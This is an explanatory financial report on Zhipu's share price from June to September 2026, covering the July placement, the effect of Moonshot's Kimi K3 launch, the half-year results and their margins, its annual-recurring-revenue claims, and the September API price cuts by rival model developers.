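Before the lock-up ended, Zhipu's shares fell by a third in ten trading days, but investors had other reasons to sell. On 24 June The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) warned them that the company might issue a large number of new shares. On 1 July Anthropic restored foreign users' access to Fable 5, which took away one of GLM-5.2's advantages. According to Stephan's *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026), a broad sell-off in chip shares in early July took more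 than 17% off Zhipu's price. The press also reported that Zhipu had withdrawn a filing for its Shanghai listing. The company denied this in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) and blamed "malicious market speculation". The approaching end of the lock-up probably contributed to the fall, but no one can separate its effect from the others.

Late on 7 July, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported that four of the cornerstone investors intended to keep their shares. They were JSC International Investment Fund, which manages money for several Beijing state funds; the investment firms WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital; and the technology company 凌云光技术, an early shareholder in Zhipu. Together they held nearly 70% of the shares about to be released from the lock-up. Their plans were not binding, and some added that any later sales would be orderly. If all four kept their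 shares, only about 8 million newly released shares could come onto the market, less than half of the existing free float.

The shares opened 2.9% lower the next morning, then climbed as high as HK$1,918 and closed up 13.4%. Li Weijie of the broker Tianfeng International told 經濟通 that investors should wait a week to see what the other cornerstone investors did. According to stheadline, another analyst, 曾永坚, thought people were betting that Zhipu and MiniMax would join the Hang Seng Index, which would oblige index funds to buy both. He called this speculation and said such buying would give large holders an ideal moment to sell. MiniMax's shares rose 12% on the same day. MiniMax announced that more than 80% of its early and cornerstone investors meant to keep their shares, but only that evening, so the announcement can't explain the rise. Something common to both companies, such as the hope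 of index buying, therefore probably helped lift Zhipu's shares, along with the promises of its own investors.

### How the July placement worked

The restriction on issuing new shares ended at the same time as the cornerstone lock-up. Within hours, after the market closed on 8 July, Zhipu began a placement, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors. It was the world's first share sale by an already listed company devoted to language models, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the bank handling it.

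A Hong Kong company must normally offer new shares to its existing shareholders first, in proportion to what they own, so a placement needs their permission. They can give it in advance by granting the board a general mandate. According to Charltons' *New HKEx Listing Rules Tightening Capital Raising by Listed Issuers*, the board may then issue new shares equal to at most 20% of existing shares, at no more than 20% below a benchmark price. The benchmark is the latest closing price or the average of the previous five, whichever is higher.

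Zhipu's shareholders had voted for such a mandate on 22 June, the day the share price peaked. It covered 89.2 million shares, and the July placement used 22% of them. With a benchmark price of HK$1,825, the board could have sold the shares for as little as HK$1,460 each without asking the shareholders again.

Zhipu appointed the investment bank CICC as its placing agent to find buyers for the shares, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜上市半年迎首批限售股解禁 擬募314億港元加碼AI布局* (2026). CICC had to look for at least six professional investors with no connection to the company. It worked on a "best effort" basis, meaning it did not promise to buy any unsold shares. It collected orders in an accelerated bookbuild, a sale completed in hours rather than weeks so that the market price has little time to fall. The term sheet set a price range of HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI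 launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

Zhipu and CICC signed the agreement before trading opened on 9 July and set the price at HK$1,588, the bottom of the range. That was 12.99% below the previous close of HK$1,825 and 6.72% below the five-day average of HK$1,702.40, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). A discount compensates investors for taking a large amount of stock at once. But the placing also let them avoid driving up the price. The 19.78 million new shares exceeded June's entire free float, and buying that many on the exchange would have pushed the price far above the previous close.

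The discount cost existing shareholders little. Charltons gives a formula for the loss:

number of new shares × percentage discount ÷ number of shares after the sale

For Zhipu the loss is 19.78 million × 12.99% ÷ 465.62 million, or 0.55%, which is about HK$10 a share at a price of HK$1,825. Existing shareholders' percentage stakes also shrank. The founders' group fell from 29.84% to 28.58%, and a 1% stake would have fallen to 0.96%.

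The sale closed on 13 July and raised HK$31.41 billion, or HK$31.37 billion after costs. The new shares made up 4.25% of the enlarged company and 8.2% of the H shares. Some reports, including 孙's, mistakenly give the H-share figure as 4.25%.

Zhipu also promised not to issue or announce any more shares for 60 days after closing, until 11 September. Buyers ask for this promise because another discounted sale soon after would reduce the value of their new shares. The promise excluded employee share awards and anything CICC agreed to. Zhipu completed its next share sale on 16 September, five days after the promise expired.

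The end of the lock-up and the placement increased the free float from 17.4 million shares to 62.8 million, or 13.5% of the company, in four trading days. Stephan took the same percentage from Bloomberg. The placement probably added more to the supply than the lock-up did, because most of the cornerstone investors had said they would not sell.

### What the money was for

By the end of June, Zhipu had spent HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it had raised in its offering, including everything set aside for research. It planned to spend the new money by the end of 2027. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) gives the division:

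- 55%, about HK$17.3 billion, for research and development. This covers new GLM models, staff, and buying or renting computing power, including the repayment of loans that Zhipu had taken out to reserve it.
- 15%, about HK$4.7 billion, for expansion, investments in other companies and acquisitions.
- 30%, about HK$9.4 billion, for running costs, short-term debts and other general purposes.

The research plans include models that can carry out tasks of more than ten thousand steps, and models that write their own code, prepare data and train other models.

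The HK$31.4 billion, about 27 billion yuan, was 37 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue and enough to cover more than eight years of adjusted losses at the 2025 rate. The company planned to spend it all in eighteen months, so shareholders were paying for a much larger business than the one in the accounts. Glenn Yin, head of research at the broker ACCM, told reporters that the money would let Zhipu compete but also put it under pressure to turn its spending into lasting commercial returns.

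### Why the shares rose on the news

Zhipu's share price rose as much as 21.8% on 9 July, to HK$2,222, and closed at HK$2,032, despite the company's sale of new shares at a 13% discount, according to HK01's *智譜解禁後即折讓13%配售籌逾310億 據報獲超額認購*.

The placement had been a possibility for two weeks, and its terms were mild. It also attracted investors whose judgement others follow. Orders exceeded the shares on offer, and the buyers included sovereign wealth funds, existing shareholders and long-only investors (funds that buy shares but do not bet against them), according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion* (2026). The twenty largest buyers received about 80% of the shares, or about HK$1.3 billion per buyer on average. Investors who received fewer shares than they had ordered could buy the rest only on the exchange. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar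 CoreX launch secondary placements*, attributed the two companies' share sales to high valuations and a favourable mood among investors.

Iluvatar, a chipmaker that had listed on the same day as Zhipu, sold shares at a 15% discount, and its share price still rose 5.9%. MiniMax also sold new shares that week, but its price fell nearly 18% on 9 July, according to am730's *智譜逆市漲11% 解禁後即折讓13%配股 傳獲超額認購 集資逾314億*. On that day 45% of MiniMax's shares came out of lock-up, compared with less than 6% of Zhipu's and 4.3% of Iluvatar's. This fits the theory that the supply of newly released shares affects the price when a lock-up ends, although three companies are too few to settle it.

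At the 9 July close of HK$2,032, the placement buyers had a gain of 28% before they had received their shares. By 16 July the price had fallen 24% to HK$1,548, slightly less than they had paid. Some of them may have sold to take the profit. The shares had lost all their gains since the end of the lock-up before investors could respond to a new model from Moonshot.

### Kimi K3 and the fall of 17 July

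Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion and DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*. Like GLM-5.2, K3 can take in a million tokens at once. It also works with images.

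Larger models usually cost more to run and aren't necessarily better. Moonshot limited the cost by dividing much of K3 into 896 blocks of parameters, called "experts", of which the model uses only 16 at a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot also reported that K3 made about 2.5 times better use of additional training resources than K2.

孙 ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall ability. GLM-5.2 had led the open models for about a month. Small differences in Moonshot's published comparisons mean little, because a coding score depends partly on the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the tests Zhipu had used to promote GLM-5.2, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and took GLM-5.2's score from Zhipu's published result in a different one, according to Moonshot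 AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot used the best score it could find for each rival, so the method was not obviously unfair.

K3 threatened the prices Zhipu could charge more than its current sales. JPMorgan had told investors in June to watch for it, because the bank's case for the shares depended on GLM's lead. An open model of at least equal quality would let other cloud companies offer the same service without paying Zhipu. They could not do this on 17 July, because Moonshot had promised the weights for the 27th. It released them that day, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Just holding them in memory takes at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Large cloud companies can easily manage that, but most of Zhipu's customers would still have to rent the model from someone.

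On Friday 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 28.49%, from HK$1,548 to HK$1,107. The drop was larger than the one in February after the company's apology to subscribers, and it reduced the market value by HK$205 billion. Investors who had bought at HK$1,588 in the placement were down 30% four days after receiving their shares, a combined paper loss of about HK$9.5 billion.

Stephan attributed the fall to K3 and to a free float small enough for one piece of news to move the price by more than 10%. 孙 put more weight on the fall in the wider market. That day the main share indices in Hong Kong and mainland China fell to new lows for the period, and the heaviest selling was in AI computing, semiconductors and memory chips, which had risen most beforehand.

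### 20 July: more models and a planned listing

Zhipu's shares fell on Monday 20 July even as the market recovered. At one point that day the Hang Seng Tech Index was up 2.6%, while Zhipu was down 12.2% at HK$972 after touching HK$937, according to etnet's *異動股｜智譜挫12％MiniMax跌半成，國產大模型同業集體技術大躍進*. MiniMax was down 5.6%.

Over the weekend, Alibaba had also previewed Qwen3.8 Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it ranked second only to Fable 5, and promised to publish the weights soon. The press expected DeepSeek to release the full version of V4 as early as the next day. One developer who had tried it thought it would probably not match K3 but would cost much less.

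Moonshot had also told investors that it might list in Hong Kong within six months. Xiong Wei of UBS had warned that the premium investors paid for Zhipu would shrink as more model developers listed. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of US$30 billion, 100 times its annual recurring revenue of US$300 million in June. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue had reached US$1 billion by July, according to 孙, so at HK$1,107 a share the company was worth about 66 times that figure. Moonshot was more expensive by this measure, but its listing would give investors another Chinese model developer to buy, and its model had just overtaken Zhipu's.

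### How much of the fall K3 can explain

Even if K3 caused all of the fall on 17 July, it accounts for HK$441, or 19%, of the HK$2,369.50 that the shares lost between 22 June and 25 September. About 60% of the loss had already happened by the close on 16 July.

K3's contribution was probably smaller, because technology shares were falling anyway. Zhipu's shares had already fallen more than 17% in the early July sell-off in chip shares, which K3 did not cause. If the sell-off on 17 July alone had caused the same percentage fall, the price would have dropped to about HK$1,285, and K3 would account for the remaining HK$178 of the day's loss, or 8% of the fall from the peak. This estimate is rough, because the two sell-offs may not have been equally severe and K3 may have caused some of the selling in other technology shares.

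Trading on Monday 20 July suggests that the true figure is nearer the upper end. The index rose that day, but Zhipu's shares fell again, on news about other Chinese models. If they had fallen on the Friday mainly because investors were nervous about technology in general, they should have recovered somewhat when the index rose.

Between the closes on 8 and 17 July, Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares both fell by about 40%, although MiniMax lost much of that on 9 July, when its lock-up ended. The two companies had different models and very different amounts of newly tradable stock. The similarity of their falls therefore suggests that investors had become willing to pay less for any listed Chinese model developer, with K3 as the most visible reason but not the only one.

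## August 2026: half-year results show fast growth and thin margins

Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, 28% above their low on 20 July. That evening the company published its first half-year results since the listing. Revenue had grown fivefold but was about 30% below analysts' forecasts, and direct costs, mainly computing, were almost three quarters of revenue. By 4 September the share price had fallen back to about HK$1,100.

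### The August recovery

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four weeks after Kimi K3, and compared its programming ability to that of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to 香港商報's *智譜發布GLM-5.3稱編程能力媲美Claude Fable 5* (2026). Zhipu also reported a gain of about 50% over GLM-5.2 on its own coding test, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The test measured how often the model finished a whole task.

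GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2. Zhipu only extended its post-training, the stage in which a finished base model practises tasks and learns from the results. Some investors wondered whether post-training was all that Zhipu could do, since its base model had 744 billion parameters and K3 had 2.8 trillion. According to 魏 (2026), in *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*, Tang Jie replied that a much larger model would gain little from the amount of training data Chinese developers have. A better model of the same size can also earn a higher margin, because it costs no more to run.

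On 20 August an anonymous model called Ox-Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, where Zhipu had also tested GLM-5 anonymously in February. It became the most used model there on its first day, and programmers ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it for free in six days. *牛来登顶、MaaS放量、AGI远征* (许, 2026) reports that Zhipu identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, and that JPMorgan had raised its target price for Zhipu by 72% to HK$1,700 because the company was getting more computing power. The increase implies an earlier target of about HK$990, so the bank must have cut its June target of HK$1,800 before raising it again.

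The shares rose 9.63% on 31 August, before the results came out, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. Zhipu joined the MSCI China index after the close that day, according to 李明明's report on the results briefing. Index funds usually buy a new member just before it joins, so they probably caused part of the rise. On the previous trading day, the shares had closed at about HK$1,090, slightly below their 17 July close. Before 31 August, they had therefore recovered only from the fall of 20 July and regained none of what they lost in the days after K3's release.

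### Revenue, research and losses

Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan, up 399.7% on a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The API platform generated 825.2 million yuan of this. Research and development spending rose 33.6% to 2.131 billion yuan, but fell from 8.4 times revenue a year earlier to 2.2 times.

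The loss attributable to shareholders was 2.071 billion yuan. Zhipu's total loss was slightly larger and shrank by 12.1%, while its adjusted loss grew by 12.1% to 1.964 billion. The two moved in opposite directions mainly because the charge for pre-listing investors' redeemable shares fell, as expected, from 429 million yuan to 22 million. The loss from operations, which excludes that charge, grew by 13% to 2.147 billion.

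Xiao Lei, the secretary to Zhipu's board, said on the results call that gross profit had begun to cover selling and administrative costs and to contribute to research. In the accounts, however, gross profit was 252 million yuan, slightly less than the 281 million yuan of selling and administrative costs. Xiao may have been excluding the cost of shares granted to employees, which was 86 million yuan across the company.

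The amount customers owed Zhipu also rose by 480 million yuan in six months, equal to half of the period's revenue. Most of the unpaid bills were less than three months old, which is normal when sales are growing fast and some customers have 60 days to pay.

### Why the group's margin fell while the API margin rose

The gross margin of the whole company fell from 50.0% to 26.4%. Over the same year, the margin on the API business rose from −0.4% to 24.6%. Both are possible because the group's margin is an average, in which each business counts according to its share of revenue:

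group margin = API share × API margin + on-premise share × on-premise margin

"On-premise" is Zhipu's name for its older business of installing models on customers' own machines.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API revenue (million yuan) | 29.1 | 825.2 |
| API share of revenue | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| API gross margin | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| On-premise revenue (million yuan) | 161.8 | 128.7 |
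| On-premise share of revenue | 84.8% | 13.5% |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 37.9% |
| Group gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% |

The group's margin was 50.0% in the first half of 2025. On-premise work contributed 50.1 percentage points and the API business subtracted 0.1. A year later the margin had fallen to 26.4%, with 21.3 points from the API business and 5.1 from on-premise work.

If both businesses had kept their 2025 margins, the change in their shares of revenue would have cut the group's margin to 7.6%. The higher API margin added almost 22 points. The on-premise margin fell, partly because customers were ordering more AI agents, which need a lot of custom development, and this reduced the group's margin by about 3 points.

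Gross profit rose from 95 million yuan to 252 million despite the lower average margin, because the API business earned 203 million, up from nothing. But the API platform brings in 86.5% of revenue, so the group's margin is unlikely to return to 50% unless the API margin gets close to that level.

### What it costs to serve a token

Zhipu's direct costs rose from 95 million yuan to 702 million, mainly because of computing fees. It rents much of its computing capacity from other companies, and the fees depend on how many chips it needs and for how long.

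When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input together, a step called prefill that takes a great deal of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token they have to read the parts of the model in use from memory, so memory speed usually matters more at this stage than arithmetic speed. One read can serve many customers' requests, so each token costs less when the servers are busy.

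A chip can combine only a limited number of requests, because it also has to store intermediate results for all the text in each one. A request containing a large computer program can take up as much memory as many short ones. Zhipu charges less for cached input, which is text the chips have processed recently, because they can reuse the stored results and skip most of the prefill. However, keeping those results available takes up memory between requests.

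US rules restrict Zhipu's access to better chips, so it increasingly relies on Chinese ones, whose weak point is memory. Its engineers wrote software that does extra arithmetic to read from memory less often, and assigned prompt processing (prefill) and answer generation to separate groups of machines. According to the results announcement, these changes tripled performance on the same hardware and made the chips about as economical for coding as mainstream imported ones.

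The cost per token also depends on utilisation, the proportion of capacity that customers use. Suppose a group of servers costs 1 million yuan a day and can process 500 billion tokens a day. At full use, a million tokens cost Zhipu 2 yuan. At 40% use they cost 5 yuan, because Zhipu pays for the servers whether or not anyone is using them. If customers pay 6 yuan per million tokens, the gross margin is 67% at full use and 17% at 40% use.

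### Why doubling the price did so little for the margin

The average price of Zhipu's API rose by about 101% between the start of the year and the end of August. Most of the increase probably came by early April. Zhipu had raised prices by 83% by the end of March, and it added 10% with GLM-5.1 on 8 April, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智譜發布新一代旗艦模型GLM-5.1，同時提價10%* (2026). Compounded, these two increases come to 101%.

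Yet the API margin rose only slightly, from about 22% in the second half of 2025, as implied by Zhipu's full-year figures, to 24.6% in the first half of 2026. If the cost of a token had stayed the same while the price doubled, the margin would have reached about 61%. Zhipu also reported that the cost of serving a token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, which should have raised the margin further.

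Timing explains part of this, because the accounts end in June and Zhipu announced the 80% saving at the end of August, after moving all of GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic to Chinese chips. Xiao gave further reasons, according to 龙玥's report on Zhipu's call with analysts. New servers cost money from the first day but take time to fill with customers, and frequent model releases leave some capacity idle during each changeover. Customers also used the most expensive models for tasks that cheaper ones could have handled.

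The 101% figure may also overstate how much more Zhipu earned from each token. Token volume grew more than 40-fold over the same eight months, so with prices twice as high, revenue should have grown about 80-fold. API revenue averaged 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, and growth on that scale would have brought it to more than 2.1 billion in August. Zhipu's own estimate for August implies less than 900 million. Much of the extra volume, such as cached input, heavy use by subscribers and the free Ox-Alpha test, must therefore have brought in little or nothing while still using computing power.

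Xiao said the company was aiming for a gross margin of about 50% within 12 to 18 months. GLM-5.3-Flash makes this harder because it sells for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, so it must also cost a tenth as much to run to earn the same margin. For this reason, Wei expected little improvement soon.

### The computing shortage and the Coding Plan

A supplier cannot save unused computing power for later. When too many customers send requests at the busiest hour, answers slow down or fail, even if many chips were idle that morning. The supplier then has to raise prices, restrict use or turn customers away.

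In February 2026, demand for GLM-5 forced Zhipu to limit subscribers' access. It had already raised the price of the Coding Plan and ended the discount for first-time buyers, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). More than 242,000 programmers were paying for Zhipu's coding service by the time it published its 2025 results.

Xiao told analysts that Zhipu then suspended sales of the plan during the first half, until its computing supply improved markedly in July. If capacity is short, it makes sense to suspend subscriptions before API sales, because an API customer who uses twice as many tokens pays about twice as much, whereas a subscriber pays the same monthly fee up to the plan's limits.

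Sales resumed in July, and in August Zhipu opened the plan to everyone at a higher price. Xiao said that subscribers' usage still grew 15-fold in August. According to the results announcement, it had grown more than 23-fold since the start of the year. If Zhipu measured both the same way, usage just before the August surge was only about 1.5 times its January level, so the suspension had held back nearly all growth for seven months. The 15-fold rise is weak evidence that programmers don't mind higher prices, because many had been unable to subscribe earlier.

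The balance sheet shows Zhipu's efforts to obtain more computing capacity. Its advance payments, mostly for computing, rose from 116 million yuan to 1.24 billion in six months. It owed computing suppliers 1.43 billion, about twice as much as in December, and its bank loans more than tripled to 2.22 billion. Zhipu planned to use some of the money from its July placement to repay such loans. Even so, it acknowledged at the end of August that computing shortages still affected its service at busy times, Ekonomim reported.

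The shortage of computing power limited Zhipu's revenue, but it probably also helped the company raise its prices, since customers had little room to bargain. More computing power would allow Zhipu to sell more tokens, but whether it could keep charging as much for them would depend on its rivals' prices.

### Testing the US$1 billion run rate

Reports in July that Zhipu's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had reached US$1 billion made the company look much larger than its accounts did. Zhipu has published ARR figures for March, July and August, and Xiao gave one for the end of June at a meeting with analysts after the results briefing. The table divides each figure by twelve and converts it at 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the results announcement.

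| Date | ARR (US$ million) | Implied monthly revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 250 | 140 |
| End of June | 530–540 | about 300 |
| Early July | 1,000 | 560 |
| August | 1,600 | 896 |

Zhipu did not report separate second-quarter results, but its half-year figures allow an estimate. The API business earned 825 million yuan from January to June. If it earned 140 million in March, it probably earned between 27 million (the monthly average for late 2025) and 140 million in each of the two months before. That leaves 405 million to 631 million for the second quarter, or 135 million to 210 million a month. An ARR of US$1 billion requires 560 million a month, roughly three to four times as much.

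The June figure is easier to reconcile with the accounts. If Zhipu's revenue was 300 million yuan in June, at most 331 million remains for April and May together, so revenue in those months can't have been much higher than in March. This is plausible, because Zhipu had suspended the Coding Plan and did not release GLM-5.2 until mid-June.

财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) dates the US$1 billion ARR to early July, when the latest complete month was June. But June's revenue times twelve is only a little over half that amount, so ARR would have had to nearly double within days. Zhipu must have used a period shorter than a month, or counted something other than revenue.

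It may have done both. Companies can also calculate ARR by multiplying one week's sales by 52, which gives a higher figure when sales are rising quickly. For August this method gave Zhipu more than US$2 billion instead of US$1.6 billion. Xiao also explained that the company's ARR counts orders, which can differ from the revenue in its accounts. If a programmer pays 1,200 yuan in July for a year's subscription, the accounts record 100 yuan a month. If Zhipu counts the whole order in July and multiplies that month by twelve, the same customer adds 14,400 yuan to ARR. The effect would have been especially large in July, when the Coding Plan went back on sale.

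Up to June, the difference between orders and revenue was modest. When customers pay for a service in advance, the company records the money as a liability until it provides the service. Those liabilities rose by 154 million yuan in the first half, equal to 19% of API revenue. If the July orders were mostly subscriptions paid in advance, the liabilities should be much higher in the next accounts.

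The US$1 billion figure from July and the half-year revenue can both be correct, because they cover different periods and count different things. Anyone who used the July figure to estimate the size of the business in the second quarter would have overestimated it by a factor of at least 2.7.

A high ARR also does not guarantee the following year's revenue. 贾乐乐 pointed out in an article on Zhipu's growth that the measure comes from software companies whose customers sign long contracts. Zhipu recorded 89.6% of its first-half revenue at the moment of sale or use, and most API customers can switch to another model at any time. Xiao nevertheless forecast an ARR of US$2.4 billion by year-end.

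Analysts were more cautious, with an average revenue forecast of 4.45 billion yuan for 2026, according to Ekonomim. That would require about 583 million yuan a month in the second half, 35% less than the August figure implies, though some analysts had probably made their forecasts before Zhipu published that figure.

### The missed forecast and the fall in early September

Analysts had expected revenue of 1.35 billion yuan for the first half, 396 million more than Zhipu reported. 魏 gave three possible reasons for the shortfall. Bank of America's analysts thought GLM-5.2 had come too late to add much revenue before the end of June. Investors may also have underestimated the price war between model developers, or expected the on-premise business to hold up better.

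The price war is the least convincing of these explanations, because Zhipu was raising its prices throughout the period. The on-premise business could account for more than half of the shortfall. It earned about 372 million yuan in the second half of 2025 but only 129 million in the next six months, so an analyst who expected it to stay level would have been about 243 million too high. The late release of GLM-5.2 could explain much of the rest, since Zhipu seems to have earned about twice as much in June as in an average month earlier in the spring.

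If these explanations are right, the missed forecast showed that Zhipu was losing its more profitable business faster than investors had assumed, not that demand for GLM was weak. Bloomberg's analysts thought low sales and the move to lower-margin cloud services might increase the company's loss in 2026. They also considered Zhipu too small to match the resources of Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. Some of these rivals were already cutting prices, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows*.

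The shares opened more than 4% lower on 1 September, according to 第一财经's *港股开盘丨恒指跌0.59% 智谱跌超4%* (2026). They closed more than 5% lower the next day, while the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 0.74%, according to 东方财富网's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.07% 智谱跌超5%* (2026). The results probably disappointed some investors, and the index funds had also finished buying. On 4 September the shares were at about HK$1,100, roughly their level before the last day of August.

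## September 2026: rival developers cut the price of AI models

Between 9 and 22 September, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of AI models, and Xiaomi released stronger models at prices it had already cut in May. Zhipu did not change its list prices. On 21 September, a long coding job cost about two to two and a half times as much on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. By the next day, OpenAI was selling a newer version of Sol for about the same price as GLM-5.3.

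### The cuts in order

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer known for low prices, had just raised them. TechNode reported that on 17 August the company introduced peak rates for 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, and charged half as much at other times. The price of a million output tokens on its V4 Flash model rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times, according to Fortune (2026).

The September cut reversed only part of that rise. DeepSeek began testing a new model, V4.1 Flash, on 8 September and released it on the 10th. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) dates DeepSeek's announcement of the lower prices to 9 September, and the first press report appeared by 9.08 that morning, before the Hong Kong market opened. The prices took effect at noon on the 10th.

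冯轶 traced the pressure on Zhipu's shares in September to this announcement. But 李 reported in *AI大模型概念股｜智譜再配股兼發CB抽水394億元，股價曾插一成可否趁低吸？* that by 14 September the shares had fallen for ten trading days in a row, so the decline began on 1 September, before the announcement. DeepSeek cannot have started the decline, though it may well have made it worse.

Outside peak hours, V4.1 Flash costs 1 yuan per million tokens of new input, 0.02 yuan for cached input and 4 yuan for output, according to TechNode (2026). The equivalent V4 Flash prices were 1.5, 0.05 and 4.5 yuan. The widely reported cut of 60% therefore applies only to cached input. The price of new input fell by 33% and that of output by 11%, and output still costs more than twice as much as it did in early August.

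Users of DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro could save more by switching to V4.1 Flash, cutting each of the three prices by 70% to 87%. DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash had outperformed V4 Pro in tests by several parties. DeepSeek had planned to move all V4 Pro requests to the new model on 14 September, but dropped the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

Three more developers released models on 22 September. The phone maker Xiaomi kept the previous version's prices for its MiMo-V2.6 models, according to IT之家's *北京大学材料科学与工程学院特聘研究员窦锦虎评价小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro*, although press lists have included it among that month's price cutters. Xiaomi had made its cut on 27 May, when it lowered the output price of its Pro model from 21 yuan, or 42 for long texts, to 6 yuan, and the price of cached input by up to 99%, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】小米MiMo-V2.5系列大模型API永久降價，減幅最多99%，全球同步調整* (2026). Within two days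 Zhipu's shares rose to HK$1,993, a record at the time though well below the peak of 22 June, so a very cheap rival was not enough to put investors off.

The quality of rival models had improved by September. MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Kimi K3, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】小米(01810)發布全新MiMo-V2.6系列大模型* (2026). A month earlier, GLM-5.3 had shared first place with K3.

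Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. It cut the price of cached input by 60%, to $0.20 per million tokens. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic said typical work would cost about 40% less, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens.

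OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna cost at most half as much as their predecessors. OpenAI had already reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% on 30 July, when cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American developers, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) explained. On 21 August it added a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. The price of new input on Luna fell from $1 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two months. Most of that drop came in July, and Zhipu's shares still rose in August.

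### One coding job on each model

Most news reports quote the price of new input, which is a poor guide to what a programmer pays. A coding agent resends the whole session so far with each request, so cached input makes up most of the cost, as Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* notes.

Suppose an agent makes 40 requests. Each adds 4,000 tokens of new text, such as program files and test results, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The second request repeats 5,000 earlier tokens, the third 10,000 and the last 195,000. Altogether, the job uses 160,000 tokens of new input, 3.9 million of cached input and 40,000 of output.

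The table gives the price in yuan per million tokens and the cost of the whole job. It converts dollar prices at 6.72 yuan.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Coding job (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1.00 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.07 | 3.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 2.00 | 0.04 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
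| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3.00 | 0.025 | 6.00 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.80 | 0.23 | 2.80 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.44 | 1.34 | 67.20 | 10.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 28.00 | 10.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.88 | 1.34 | 134.40 | 14.92 |

The OpenAI figures are the short-context rates on OpenAI's price page. The cached price for GLM-5.3 is that of its successor, GLM-5.4, which Zhipu launched in December at the same prices, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*. The calculation assumes that all earlier text is still in the cache. It leaves out the extra fee that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for adding text to the cache, which would make their models somewhat more expensive to use.

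GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper than DeepSeek's model for new input and output, even at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. But its cached input costs more than eleven times as much and makes up 0.90 yuan of the 1.14 yuan bill. On a job of this kind, GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper for the first four requests, and DeepSeek off-peak is cheaper from the fifth. At peak rates, DeepSeek becomes cheaper at the 23rd request.

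Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-Flash with a temporary 50% discount, which would cut the cost of the job to 0.57 yuan, still more than DeepSeek's off-peak price. In August, 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) pointed out that Zhipu's cached price was higher than that of DeepSeek's older V4 Flash, which then cost 0.05 yuan off-peak.

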